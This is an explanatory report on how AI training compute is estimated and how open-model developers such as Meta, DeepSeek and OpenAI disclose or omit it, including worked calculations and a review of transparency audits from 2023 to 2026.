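# Which open model developers disclose training compute and which omit it

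## What training compute is and how it can be reported

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Its unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation such as an addition or a multiplication. Training a large language model can take 10^24 FLOP or more. Chip makers use a similar abbreviation, FLOPS or FLOP/s, for the number of these operations a chip can perform per second.

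A language model consists of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and it learns from text split into tokens, which are often parts of words. A dense model uses every parameter to process every token. In a mixture-of-experts model, most parameters sit in separate blocks called experts, and a router sends each token through only a few of them. The parameters used for a given token are called active parameters. Beam, the first model from the developer Reflection, has 501 billion parameters, of which 23.4 billion are active, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

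"Open" can mean open-weight or fully open. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters (its weights) anyone can download, whatever else the developer withholds. A fully open model also comes with its training code and its training data, or the means to rebuild the data. Anyone with the weights can count the parameters, but can't tell from them how many tokens the model was trained on or how long the chips ran. With the code and data, an outsider can usually work out the token count too. With only the weights, outsiders have to rely on what the developer discloses, typically in a technical report or a model card, the short document published with a model to describe it.

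Outsiders want to know a model's training compute because it tracks what training cost. It also helps them tell whether a model improved through better methods or simply more computing, as Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, points out in its appeal to developers, *Please Report Your Compute*. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) notes that regulators like the measure because they can estimate it before training starts, but calls it an imperfect proxy for risk.

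### Counting the operations

The first way to calculate training compute needs only the model's size and the amount of text:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The 6 comes from the operations that training performs with one parameter for one token. In the forward pass, when the model makes its prediction, it multiplies an incoming number by the parameter and adds the product to a running sum, which takes 2 operations. The backward pass then works back through the layers from the error in the prediction. Each layer calculates how the error would change if its inputs changed, which it passes to the layer before, and how the error would change if the parameter changed, which determines the adjustment. Each of these calculations takes as many operations as the forward pass, so the backward pass takes 4 and the total is 6. *TESSERA v2* (2026), a paper on models of satellite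 data, writes this out for a single layer, and *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, reaches the same number by counting one multiplication and one addition, then multiplying by three. Adjusting the parameters also takes computation, but developers do it once for a large batch of tokens, so it adds very little per token.

The formula omits attention, the work of comparing each token with earlier tokens in its context. This omission can be significant because attention grows with the length of the context without adding parameters. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), which later users of the formula tend to cite, gives the ratio of omitted to counted compute for a standard dense design as the context length divided by 12 times the model's width (the length of the list of numbers that represents each token inside the model). At a width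 of 5,000, a context of 6,000 tokens adds 10 per cent, and a context of 60,000 tokens doubles the total. Newer designs reduce the omission by restricting attention in most layers to nearby tokens; Reflection puts the omitted attention at about 2 per cent for Beam's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large amount of text.

An invented model makes the arithmetic easier to follow. Suppose it has 100 billion parameters, 20 billion of them active, and its developer trains it on 10 trillion tokens:

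6 × (20 × 10^9) × (10 × 10^12) = 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP

Someone who used all 100 billion parameters by mistake would get 6 × 10^24, five times too much. A less obvious error can come from the unit. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* warns that some authors and measuring tools count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation. That convention halves the figure for the same run.

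### Counting chip time

The second way starts from the hardware:

training compute = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

Peak speed is the manufacturer's figure for the maximum speed of one chip. Utilisation is the share of that peak that training achieves. It is well below 100 per cent, mostly because chips spend time waiting for data from their own memory or for results from other chips.

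Let the invented model's developer use 1,000 chips for 1,000 hours, about six weeks. That makes 1 million GPU-hours, the number of chips multiplied by the hours each ran. Each chip has a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second, and utilisation is one third:

1,000 × 3,600,000 × 10^15 × 1/3 = 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP

The two methods agree because the example was built that way. If the developer publishes the number of chips and the hours but omits the utilisation, an outsider has to guess it, and any percentage error in the guess produces the same percentage error in the compute estimate. A guess of 50 per cent gives 1.8 × 10^24, which is one and a half times the true figure, and a guess of 20 per cent gives 0.72 × 10^24, which is 40 per cent too low.

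The figure for peak speed can also be wrong, because a chip runs faster on lower-precision numbers. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) gives NVIDIA's H800 chip a peak of 0.99 × 10^15 FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers and 1.51 × 10^15 with 8-bit numbers. If a developer names the chip but omits the number format, its peak speed is uncertain by about 50 per cent.

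Reflection published enough about Beam to estimate its training compute by both methods. Counting operations over 23.8 trillion pretraining tokens gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. For the hardware method, Beam's run used 6,144 chips for 21.9 days, each with a peak of 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP per second and 21 per cent utilisation in steady running. Multiplying these figures gives 5.5 × 10^24 FLOP, about 64 per cent higher. Most of the gap comes from interruptions. The run needed 103 recoveries, and the chips were slow to return to full speed after each one, which lowered average utilisation to 18 per cent. Only 77 per cent of the elapsed time went into steps that contributed to the finished model; the rest went on failures, repeated work and other uses of the cluster. With both corrections, the hardware method gives 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, within 10 per cent of the first result.

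An outsider without those details would have overestimated Beam's training compute by a factor of two to four. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for its database, gives 30 to 50 per cent as the typical utilisation for large training runs. Applying that range to Beam's chip count and training days yields between 7.8 × 10^24 and 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

Agreement between the two methods is limited evidence that the estimate is right, because the utilisation figure usually depends on the first formula. Developers normally calculate utilisation, rather than reading it off the chips, by multiplying the tokens processed per second by the operations each token requires and dividing by peak speed. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) defines the measure this way. Reflection used 6 operations per active parameter in this calculation, so a match between the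 two results can show that time and tokens were recorded consistently, but not that 6 was the right multiplier.

Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it has the information, because estimating compute from hardware often requires assuming a utilisation rate. The European Commission (2025) accepts either method in its guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models, as long as the developer believes the estimate is accurate to within 30 per cent.

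### What developers publish, and what follows from it

Developers disclose anything from a full account of their training compute to nothing. The table lists the possibilities from most to least informative, using the invented model as the example.

| What the developer publishes | The invented model | What an outsider can derive |
|---|---|---|
| A total with its method | 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP in pretraining, from 20 billion active parameters and 10 trillion tokens | The total, which stages it covers, and a check on the arithmetic |
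| A bare total | 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP | The total, with no way to tell what it includes |
| GPU-hours and chip type | 1 million hours on a named chip | A rough cost; about 1.1 to 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP at 30 to 50 per cent utilisation |
| Size and tokens | 20 billion active parameters, 10 trillion tokens | 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP for training on those tokens; nothing about hardware or cost |
| Chip type only | A named chip | The peak speed of one chip, and no total |
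| Nothing | | The parameter count, from the weights; a guess at compute from test scores |

The order in the middle of the ranking is debatable. Model size and token count often give a tighter estimate of total FLOP than GPU-hours do, because nobody has to guess utilisation. GPU-hours rank higher because they provide information that can't be calculated from model size. For example, they can be used to estimate cost, which for the invented run is between $1.5 million and $3 million at the $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour that Denain and Wu assume. They can also cover later stages of training, or hours lost to crashes, if the developer included them. But GPU-hours are close to useless without the chip type, because a current chip does far more work in an hour than one from ten years ago.

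Even official estimates have to fill gaps with assumptions. The European Commission estimated that one language model of about a billion parameters took 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP to train. The model card listed the chip type and 370,000 GPU-hours, and the Commission assumed a utilisation of 50 per cent. Assuming 25 per cent would have halved the estimate.

For an open-weight model, the token count matters most because the released files already show the other inputs. The weights show the model's size, and a mixture-of-experts model's configuration files show how many experts each token uses. If the developer also states the number of training tokens, readers can estimate most of the pretraining compute, even without a FLOP figure. Without the token count, they can't use the more reliable of the two methods.

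When none of the inputs are known, outsiders can estimate training compute from a model's test scores. Epoch AI fits curves that relate scores on standard tests to compute for models where it knows both, then uses the curves to estimate compute for models where it knows only the scores. It tested the method by hiding known cases in turn, and the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Some estimates were much further off, such as the 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-V2, whose true value was 1.0 × 10^24. Many of the models people now most want to know about are "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch AI declined to use the method on these models because their scores may relate differently to training compute.

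### What a figure can leave out

A stated figure nearly always refers to the final training run, which produced the released model. Before that run, a developer tries out ideas on smaller models, abandons some runs, and trains models it never releases. Denain and Wu compared the estimated cost of final training runs with total spending on research computing at three companies. The share was 9.6 per cent at OpenAI in 2024, and 12.3 per cent and 22.6 per cent at the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax. The MiniMax figure depends on a very rough estimate for a single video model, and falls to about 12 per cent without it. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do, so the final run's share of FLOP is probably somewhat larger than its share of spending. If the invented model followed the same spending pattern, a final run costing $2 million would be part of a research computing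 budget of roughly $10 million to $20 million.

Omitting reinforcement learning is more of a problem, because it is part of making the released model. In this stage, which follows pretraining, the model generates answers and is trained to make high-scoring ones more likely. The pretraining token count excludes these tokens, and each takes more compute than a pretraining token. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts one forward pass to generate the text, another for a reference copy of the model to evaluate it, and the usual forward and backward passes to train on it. These take 2, 2 and 6 operations per parameter per token, for a total of 10.

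Reinforcement learning used to take so little compute that it could be ignored. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* estimates that the reasoning training of OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, probably took less than a tenth of the pretraining compute of GPT-4o. For Beam, by contrast, Reflection ran reinforcement learning on about 10,500 chips for about four weeks. That is some 7 million GPU-hours if all the chips were busy throughout, compared with 3.2 million for pretraining. The gap in FLOP must be narrower, and pretraining may even have used more, because most of the reinforcement learning chips were generating text, a task with low utilisation. The formula 6 × active parameters × pretraining tokens includes none of the reinforcement learning compute.

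Synthetic data, text that a model writes for use in training, raises a similar problem. Suppose 1 trillion of the invented model's 10 trillion training tokens come from a larger "teacher" model with 200 billion active parameters. Generating text requires only the forward pass, so producing those tokens takes 2 × (200 × 10^9) × 10^12, or 4 × 10^23 FLOP, a third of the invented model's own training run. If the developer keeps only one sample in ten, generation takes 4 × 10^24 FLOP, more than three times that run. Training the teacher on 10 trillion tokens would have taken another 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

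Convention determines which of these sums belong in the total. The European Commission would have the developer count the compute used to generate the text, including discarded samples, unless the text is publicly accessible. It excludes the compute used to train the teacher and to run failed experiments whose only product is what people learned from them. For the same model, a developer that follows those rules could report 5.2 × 10^24 FLOP and one that only multiplies out the formula could report 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, and both would be correct by their own definitions.

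## How audits judge disclosure and what they found from 2023 to 2026

The main audit of what AI companies publish is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a project of Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) and researchers at other universities. A foundation model is a large model, such as a language model, that people adapt to many uses. Assessors score each company's flagship model on 100 yes-or-no indicators, giving one point for each particular fact the company has published.

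*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) has nine indicators on compute, each worth one point. Two are for FLOP totals, one for the final training run and one that also includes experiments. The total for the final run has to cover every stage of training, and the company has to describe how it measured or estimated it. The other seven indicators are for the duration of the final run, the number and type of chips, the compute provider (whoever owns the chips), the division of computing among the company's teams, and the energy use, carbon emissions and water use of training.

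The Index team asks companies to report on themselves. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 30 per cent agreed in 2025, down from 74 per cent in 2024. Seven companies sent reports in 2025, including Google, IBM, Meta and OpenAI. For six others, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral, the team compiled reports from public documents, using an AI agent to help search. Two team members scored each indicator separately. They agreed 89.4 per cent of the time and settled the rest by discussion. Companies could then correct or add to their disclosures, which raised scores by almost 10 points on average. A score therefore partly reflects how much effort the company put into the process.

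### Three editions that are hard to compare

The mean score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 41 in 2025, but these scores are not directly comparable because the method changed both times. In 2023 the team counted only what companies had already made public. In 2024 companies could also publish new facts in their reports to the Index, and they did so for an average of 16.6 indicators, which accounts for much of the rise. The team then rewrote the indicators for 2025, when 55 were new, 36 were altered versions of old ones and only 9 stayed the same. The set of companies also changed.

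Some of the decline in the mean scores is probably due to companies publishing less. Seven of the nine companies in both the 2024 and 2025 editions lost points, with large losses for Meta (29 points) and Mistral (37). But the means can't show how much of the decline is instead due to stricter tests.

According to Stanford CRFM's *AI21 Labs* (2024), the Israeli developer AI21 Labs reported 6 × 10^23 FLOP and eight weeks of training for its Jurassic-2 model, and earned a point for each. Neither answer would clearly pass in 2025. The 2024 wording didn't require a method for the FLOP total, and the company gave none. The 2025 wording added hardware hours to the duration question, and the company hadn't reported those either.

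AI21 then stopped disclosing the figures. Its 2025 flagship was a different model, the open-weight Jamba 1.6, and Stanford CRFM's *AI21 Transparency Report* lists both FLOP and duration as "Not Disclosed". The company did name its cloud providers and reported using about 1,500 processors, roughly 60 per cent of them from NVIDIA and 40 per cent from Google. When asked for the size of the training data, it gave the number of parameters instead. Without the training time or the token count, outsiders can't calculate compute from the number of chips or parameters. AI21 still finished third in the 2025 Index with 66 points, so a high overall score doesn't guarantee a usable compute figure.

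### Compute scores in 2025

| Company and model | Weights | Compute score | What earned the points |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, Granite 3.3 | Open | 100% | All nine indicators |
| Writer, Palmyra X5 | Closed | 100% | All nine indicators |
| DeepSeek, R1 | Open | 44% | Duration, chips, provider, division among teams |
| AI21 Labs, Jamba 1.6 | Open | 22% | Chips, provider |
| Meta, Llama 4 | Open | 22% | Provider, carbon emissions |
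| Alibaba, Qwen 3 | Open | 11% | Provider |
| Amazon, Nova Premier | Closed | 11% | Provider |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | Closed | 11% | Provider |
| xAI, Grok 3 | Closed | 11% | Provider |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | Closed | 0% | |
| Midjourney, V7 | Closed | 0% | |
| Mistral, Medium 3 | Closed | 0% | |
| OpenAI, o3 | Closed | 0% | |

The average compute score was 26 per cent, but most of the companies disclosed less than that suggests. Nine earned at least one compute point, and the same nine named their compute provider, so a company with a score of 11 per cent earned its only point by naming its provider. A provider's name doesn't help in estimating training compute. Only IBM and Writer gave a FLOP total that satisfied the assessors.

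As a group, the five developers that release weights did better, earning 18 of 45 possible compute points (40 per cent) compared with 12 of 72 (17 per cent) for the eight closed developers. Without the perfect score in each group, the shares fall to 25 and 5 per cent. Five companies are too few to support a general rule, though, and IBM and Alibaba differ far more than the two groups do.

The Index also leaves out much of the open-weight field. The 2025 edition scored closed flagship models from Google, OpenAI and Mistral, so it contains no evidence about Google's Gemma, OpenAI's gpt-oss or Mistral's open-weight models. Mistral's score of zero is for Mistral Medium 3. NVIDIA and Microsoft declined to take part, and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI didn't reply. The team also excludes universities and non-profit organisations, which run many of the fully open projects.

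### An audit of individual releases

A newer audit, *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026), fills some of these gaps by scoring releases rather than companies. It applies 24 of the Index's 2025 indicators to 41 entries from 17 model families. An entry is one release, or several variants that the developer documented together. The paper classes 27 entries as open-weight and 14 as open source or reproducible, which roughly corresponds to fully open. Four of the 24 indicators cover compute: the FLOP total for the final run, its duration, the chips and the provider.

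They considered only the pretraining of base models, and worked from technical reports and other official documents. An earlier report counted towards a later model only if the developer had stated that the information still applied. Without that statement, a model family could lose a point even if the developer had not changed its practice or withdrawn anything.

ChatGPT, running GPT-5.6, extracted the evidence and proposed the scores. Both researchers then checked every score against the sources, one after the other. The second saw the first's records, which could have influenced the judgement. They didn't calculate a rate of agreement because they hadn't scored independently. A single variant could earn a point for its whole group, so some entries look better than any one model in them.

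The choice of entries matters more. Except for two entries in the Marin family, the sample includes only models with a technical report or research paper. This rule excludes some of the least documented releases, such as Llama 4, for which Meta published no technical report (Stanford University, 2025). The sample also contains no gpt-oss, NVIDIA or IBM models.

These are the scores for the ten families with more than one entry:

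| Family | Entries, in order | All indicators (of 24) | Compute (of 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama (Meta) | 1, 2, 3.1 | 10, 6, 8 | 2, 1, 2 |
| Falcon (TII) | First models, 2, Mamba, H1 | 10, 4, 7, 6 | 2, 1, 1, 0 |
| Gemma (Google) | 1, 2, 3 | 5, 5, 4 | 2, 2, 1 |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 1, 2, 2.5, 3 | 5, 3, 3, 5 | 0, 0, 0, 1 |
| Phi (Microsoft) | 1.5, 3, 4, 4-mini | 5, 9, 7, 3 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| DeepSeek | LLM, MoE, V2, V3, V3.2, V4-Flash | 6, 6, 6, 5, 4, 3 | 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 |
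| Mistral | 7B, Mixtral, Ministral 3 | 1, 1, 3 | 0, 0, 0 |
| OLMo (Ai2), fully open | 1, 2, 3 | 15, 17, 17 | 1, 2, 1 |
| K2 (LLM360), fully open | K2, K2 V2 | 17, 15 | 2, 0 |
| Marin, fully open | 8B, 32B | 16, 16 | 2, 2 |

From one entry to the next, the total fell 11 times, rose 6 times and stayed the same 7 times. This is a weak tendency towards less disclosure, and it varies by family. DeepSeek's total held steady, then fell by a point with each of three consecutive releases. Llama and Falcon dropped sharply after their first entries and only partly recovered. Qwen's last entry scored the same as its first. Every fully open entry scored higher than every open-weight one, partly because fully open models by definition publish their data and code, which earns points.

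None of the 27 open-weight entries met the criterion for disclosing the final training run's FLOP total. Among the 14 fully open entries, only OLMo 2 and Cerebras-GPT, a model family from the chip maker Cerebras, met it. Across all comparisons between successive entries, the four compute indicators had six gains and ten losses.

Of those 16 gains and losses, 13 concern the chips or the provider. One concerns the duration, a point Llama lost after its first release. The other two concern the FLOP total, where OLMo 2 gained the point and OLMo 3 lost it. No open-weight model had ever passed the FLOP indicator, so it couldn't record a decline for that group. The scores therefore can't be used to tell whether developers of open-weight models state totals less often than they used to.

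The audit also found that 23 of the 27 open-weight entries met the criterion for training data size; the exceptions were Gemma 3 and the three Mistral entries. Language model developers usually give this size as a token count, so outsiders can estimate the pretraining compute of most of these models, even though none of them passed the compute test.

### Whether a bare total counts as disclosure

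Llama 3.1 is the hardest case to judge. Meta published the model's pretraining budget (3.8 × 10^25 FLOP) and GPU-hours, but Islam and Zaman scored it zero for final-run compute because Meta hadn't explained how it measured or estimated the total.

There is a good argument that this is too strict. Llama 3.1 has the same score on this indicator as Mistral 7B, even though Meta published a compute total and Mistral 7B's developer earned no credit for anything about compute or the size of its data. Readers can also partly recover the missing method, because Meta disclosed the number of training tokens, which lets them check the total against the usual formula. If a total without a method earns no more credit than disclosing nothing, the audit gives developers no reason to publish one.

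The first argument for strict scoring is that a compute total can vary greatly with what it counts. For the invented model in the previous section, counting the generation of synthetic data more than quadrupled the total. The word "budget" is also ambiguous, because it could mean the compute Meta planned to use rather than the compute it used. The criterion covers all stages of training, and a pretraining budget leaves out the later ones. Wan and colleagues tightened several indicators because earlier editions had given points for disclosures that weren't useful. Describing a method takes a sentence or two, and the developers that passed managed to do it.

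Strict scoring makes more sense for newer models with long reinforcement learning runs like Beam's, because a reader who wrongly guesses which stages an unexplained total covers could be far off. But a single yes-or-no score is still a poor way to distinguish a total without a method from no total at all. Giving one point for the number and another for the explanation would still require a method for full marks, and would show that Meta gave a number.

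A zero is even less informative for a fully open model. Twelve of the 14 fully open entries failed the final-run test, although all 14 came with training code and enough information to rebuild the data. Outsiders can therefore usually calculate the compute themselves. Islam and Zaman state that a zero means insufficient disclosure under the criterion. It is not evidence of secrecy, especially for OLMo 3.

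### Why GPU-hours fail the test of duration

A total in GPU-hours doesn't show how long training took. A million GPU-hours could be 1,000 chips running for six weeks or 10,000 chips running for four days. To pass the duration criterion, a developer has to give the hardware hours, the type of chip, and the elapsed time in hours, days or weeks. The auditors judged that only two of the 41 entries did this, Llama 1 and the fully open BLOOM.

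Meta disclosed that pretraining the Llama 4 models took 7.38 million hours on NVIDIA's H100 chips, but Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report* gave it no point for final-run compute because the figure wasn't in FLOP. Meta also got no point for duration, because it gave no elapsed time, or for hardware, because it didn't give the number of chips. It missed the energy point because it listed the power of each chip, 700 watts, instead of the energy used. Readers can approximate the energy by multiplying the hours by the power per chip, which gives about 5,200 megawatt-hours.

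Estimating training compute does not require elapsed time. The same GPU-hours at the same utilisation give the same number of operations, whether the run took four days or six weeks. Elapsed time matters for other questions, such as how large a cluster the developer had and how soon it could train another model. The duration score is therefore a poor guide to whether a developer has disclosed its compute, and Meta's three zeros do not mean that Llama 4's compute is unknown.

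DeepSeek scored higher with the same kind of disclosure because it also gave the size of its cluster. Its report on DeepSeek-V3, the model from which it built R1, gives GPU-hours, a cluster size of 2,048 chips, and a training rate of 3.7 days per trillion tokens. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* calculates from these figures that pretraining took about 55 days, and awards the point for duration. It also takes "our cluster" to mean that DeepSeek owned the chips, and awards the point for the provider.

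Islam and Zaman used the same criteria and gave DeepSeek-V3 zero for both. They may have wanted an explicit answer where the Stanford team accepted an inference. Without these two points, DeepSeek's compute score in the Index would drop from 44 to 22 per cent, the same as Meta's.

The Stanford assessors were also inconsistent about crediting figures that could be calculated from other disclosures. They noted that outsiders could estimate DeepSeek's FLOP from the published GPU-hours, but gave no point for it. Converting GPU-hours into days takes only a division once the chip count is known, while converting them into FLOP requires a guess at utilisation, which could justify treating the two differently. But DeepSeek had also published its token count, which allows an estimate of the pretraining total without that guess. The scores therefore depend on both what a developer published and how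 much an assessor was willing to calculate from it.

### Looking for any sign of the chips

A third audit covered far more models but checked only for signs of which company's chips a developer had used for training. Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed*, examined the 4,000 most-downloaded models, as of early May 2026, on Hugging Face, the website where most developers post their weights. They found no such signs for more than 40 per cent of the models. NVIDIA was by far the most common maker, with signs of its chips for 1,581 of 3,876 models.

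The search was mostly automatic. A program checked each model's card, along with its research paper and code repository if they existed, for keywords. Some keywords counted as strong evidence and could settle the result on their own. When the evidence was weaker, a language model decided.

One of the strong words was "CUDA", the name of NVIDIA's software for programming its chips. This is a serious weakness because the word often appears in instructions for running a finished model. A developer could train on Google's chips, post sample code for users with NVIDIA hardware, and be counted as disclosing NVIDIA training chips. The same problem affects other chipmakers, since the list of signs includes Apple's tools for running models on its own devices and two Baidu chips that the researchers themselves label as being for inference (running a model rather than training it).

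The program also missed some disclosures. It didn't track every chip maker, and Ríos and colleagues found that some Chinese developers disclose their hardware only in Chinese-language announcements, which the search didn't cover. The program probably missed fewer disclosures than it wrongly counted, because CUDA is so common in sample code. If so, the share of popular models whose developers don't disclose the training chips is higher than 40 per cent, possibly much higher.

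Even a perfect count would cover only chip makers, and a maker's name alone isn't enough to estimate compute. The 40 per cent figure therefore doesn't mean that the other 60 per cent disclose their training compute.

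## Developers that publish GPU-hours: Meta and OpenAI

Meta published the chip type, GPU-hours and number of training tokens for each Llama generation from 2023 to 2025, so outsiders can estimate compute from the GPU-hours and from the token count, then compare the results. OpenAI published GPU-hours for its two gpt-oss models in August 2025, but described the training data only as "trillions of tokens".

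### Llama 1 to Llama 3.1

The table shows the largest model from each of the first three generations and both released Llama 4 models. Meta reported the chips, hours and tokens, while the last two columns are outside estimates. Compute is estimated as 6 × active parameters × tokens, and implied utilisation is that compute divided by the most the chips could have performed in the same hours at their 16-bit peak. That peak is 312 × 10^12 FLOP per second for NVIDIA's A100 and 989 × 10^12 for its H100.

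| Model | Chip | GPU-hours | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Implied utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 65B (February 2023) | A100 | 1.02 million | 1.4 trillion | 5.5 × 10^23 | 48% |
| Llama 2 70B (July 2023) | A100 | 1.72 million | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10^23 | 43% |
| Llama 3.1 405B (July 2024) | H100 | 30.84 million | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | 35% |
| Llama 4 Scout (April 2025) | H100 | 5.0 million | About 40 trillion | 4.1 × 10^24 | 23% |
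| Llama 4 Maverick (April 2025) | H100 | 2.38 million | About 22 trillion | 2.2 × 10^24 | 26% |

Meta published enough about Llama 1 to reconstruct its GPU-hours. Each chip processed about 380 tokens per second, so 2,048 chips needed about 21 days for 1.4 trillion tokens, or 1.02 million GPU-hours. Meta also estimated that developing the four Llama 1 models had taken 2,048 A100s about five months, or some 7.5 million GPU-hours. The four final training runs took 1.8 million of those, roughly a quarter. For Llama 2, Meta gave hours only for the models themselves, 3.3 million across four sizes, including a 34-billion-parameter model that it didn't release with the others.

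Llama 3.1 405B is the only model in the table with a FLOP total from Meta, 3.8 × 10^25. The formula gives the same answer:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) = 3.79 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta didn't explain how it calculated the total, but given the match, it almost certainly used the standard formula. The total therefore probably leaves out attention and all training after pretraining. The match also suggests that the total describes the run Meta carried out, not just a plan, because the total follows from the number of tokens in that run.

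The GPU-hours support the total too. At peak speed, 30.84 million H100-hours would provide 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP. Meta reported utilisation of 38 to 43 per cent, which gives 4.2 to 4.7 × 10^25 FLOP, or 10 to 24 per cent more than the stated total. Lost time can explain most of the difference. Meta reported more than 90 per cent effective training time during one 54-day stretch of pretraining. If the whole run lost 10 per cent of its time, the estimate falls to between 3.8 and 4.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

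An outsider who assumed the usual utilisation of 30 to 50 per cent would have estimated 3.3 to 5.5 × 10^25 FLOP for Llama 3.1 405B, a range that includes the stated total, but the same assumption does not hold for Llama 4.

### Llama 4

Meta's model card for Llama 4, which NVIDIA's *llama-4-scout-17b-16e-instruct* reproduces, has no FLOP total. It lists tokens and GPU-hours for two mixture-of-experts models, Scout and Maverick. Scout has 109 billion parameters and Maverick 400 billion, but each uses only 17 billion per token:

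Scout: 6 × (17 × 10^9) × (40 × 10^12) = 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP

Maverick: 6 × (17 × 10^9) × (22 × 10^12) = 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP

At their 16-bit peak, the chips could have performed 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP in Scout's GPU-hours and 8.5 × 10^24 in Maverick's, which gives the utilization figures of 23 and 26 per cent. If Meta had omitted the token counts, an outsider assuming 30 to 50 per cent utilization would have estimated 5.3 to 8.9 × 10^24 FLOP for Scout, which is between 30 per cent above the formula's result and more than twice that result.

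Utilisation this low is surprising because Meta had done better on the same type of chip. Dividing each model's compute by its GPU-hours gives a speed per GPU of 341 × 10^12 FLOP per second for Llama 3.1 405B, 262 × 10^12 for Maverick and 227 × 10^12 for Scout. Meta's launch post, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), reports 390 × 10^12 for Llama 4 Behemoth, a third and much larger model that Meta was training on 32,000 GPUs. At Behemoth's speed, Scout would have taken 2.9 million GPU-hours instead of 5.0 million, and Maverick 1.6 million instead of 2.38 million.

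Meta trained Behemoth with 8-bit numbers, which an H100 can process at up to twice its 16-bit speed. If it trained the smaller models the same way, they used only 11 and 13 per cent of the chips' peak 8-bit speed.

One possible cause is the time chips spend waiting. In a mixture-of-experts model, the experts are usually spread over many chips, and tokens must travel to the right ones. Scout and Maverick do much less arithmetic per token than Behemoth, which has 288 billion active parameters, so communication could take up a larger share of their time. The number of experts can't be the whole explanation, because Maverick has 128 and Scout only 16, yet Maverick's chips did more counted work per hour. Failures and restarts would lower the average further. Reflection's Beam, another mixture-of-experts model, averaged 18 per cent with interruptions included, so Llama 4's rates aren't unusual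 for this design.

The chips may also have done work that the formula doesn't count. Meta trained Scout with contexts of 256,000 tokens. In a standard dense model with a width of 5,000, attention over a context that long would take more than four times as much compute as everything the formula counts. The real effect is much smaller if most layers attend only to nearby tokens or if most of the training used shorter contexts. Meta gave no breakdown of the 40 trillion tokens by context length.

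Distillation could also explain the extra compute. Meta trained Maverick to imitate Behemoth's predictions. For most of the data, it could reuse predictions from Behemoth's own training, but for new data it had to run Behemoth to get them. A forward pass through Behemoth takes 2 × 288 billion = 576 billion FLOP per token, while training Maverick takes 6 × 17 billion = 102 billion, so even a small amount of new data would add a lot of compute. If Maverick's chips ran at Behemoth's speed and these forward passes made up all the unexplained compute, they would cover about 1.9 trillion tokens, or 9 per cent of Maverick's data. Meta didn't state whether Maverick's GPU-hours include this work.

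The cause of the discrepancy determines which estimate is right. If the chips were idle, the formula gives roughly the correct training compute and the GPU-hours only show that the run was inefficient. If they were computing attention or teacher passes, the formula is too low. At Behemoth's speed, Scout's chips would have performed 7.0 × 10^24 FLOP, about 70 per cent more than the formula gives. Meta's disclosure reveals the discrepancy, but it isn't detailed enough to establish the cause.

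The biggest omission is Behemoth itself, which has no row in the card. Meta described its training data as a mixture of more than 30 trillion tokens without specifying how many Behemoth would see. If it was 30 trillion, the formula gives:

6 × (288 × 10^9) × (30 × 10^12) = 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP

Behemoth's estimated training compute is more than Llama 3.1 405B's and about eight times that of Scout and Maverick combined. At the speed Meta reported, the run would take about 37 million H100-hours, five times the 7.38 million in the Llama 4 model card. Behemoth was still training when Meta published the post, so this estimate is for a planned run that may have ended differently. Even so, the card may cover only a small part of the compute behind Llama 4.

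### Meta's models since Llama 4

According to *Life After Llama*, Meta's next model, Muse Spark, came a year later and was the first product of the company's new Superintelligence Labs. The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* points out that Meta broke with its Llama practice by keeping the weights closed.

Meta returned to open weights in August 2026 with Muse Glimmer, a dense model of about 30 billion parameters that can run on a home computer. Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, a model card for compressed versions, lists the sources of the training data as public data, data from third parties, and information from Meta's own products. The card that NVIDIA (2026) published for the same model lists the training data size as "Undisclosed".

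Meta followed up in October with a technical report, *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026). Its main text gives no token count, GPU-hours or FLOP total for the final run. To choose a design, the team trained series of small models and plotted their results against GPU-hours. It set the ratio of tokens to parameters for each design from its allocated GPU-hours and expected utilisation, and the ratio for the dense design was 550. Meta therefore evidently had a GPU-hour budget and a utilisation estimate for this model but left both out.

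If the final run kept to 550 tokens per parameter, Muse Glimmer trained on 14 to 16 trillion tokens, depending on whether the ratio applies to the 25.2 billion parameters in the main language layers or to all 29.6 billion. The formula then gives 2.1 to 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP, similar to Llama 4 Maverick's training compute.

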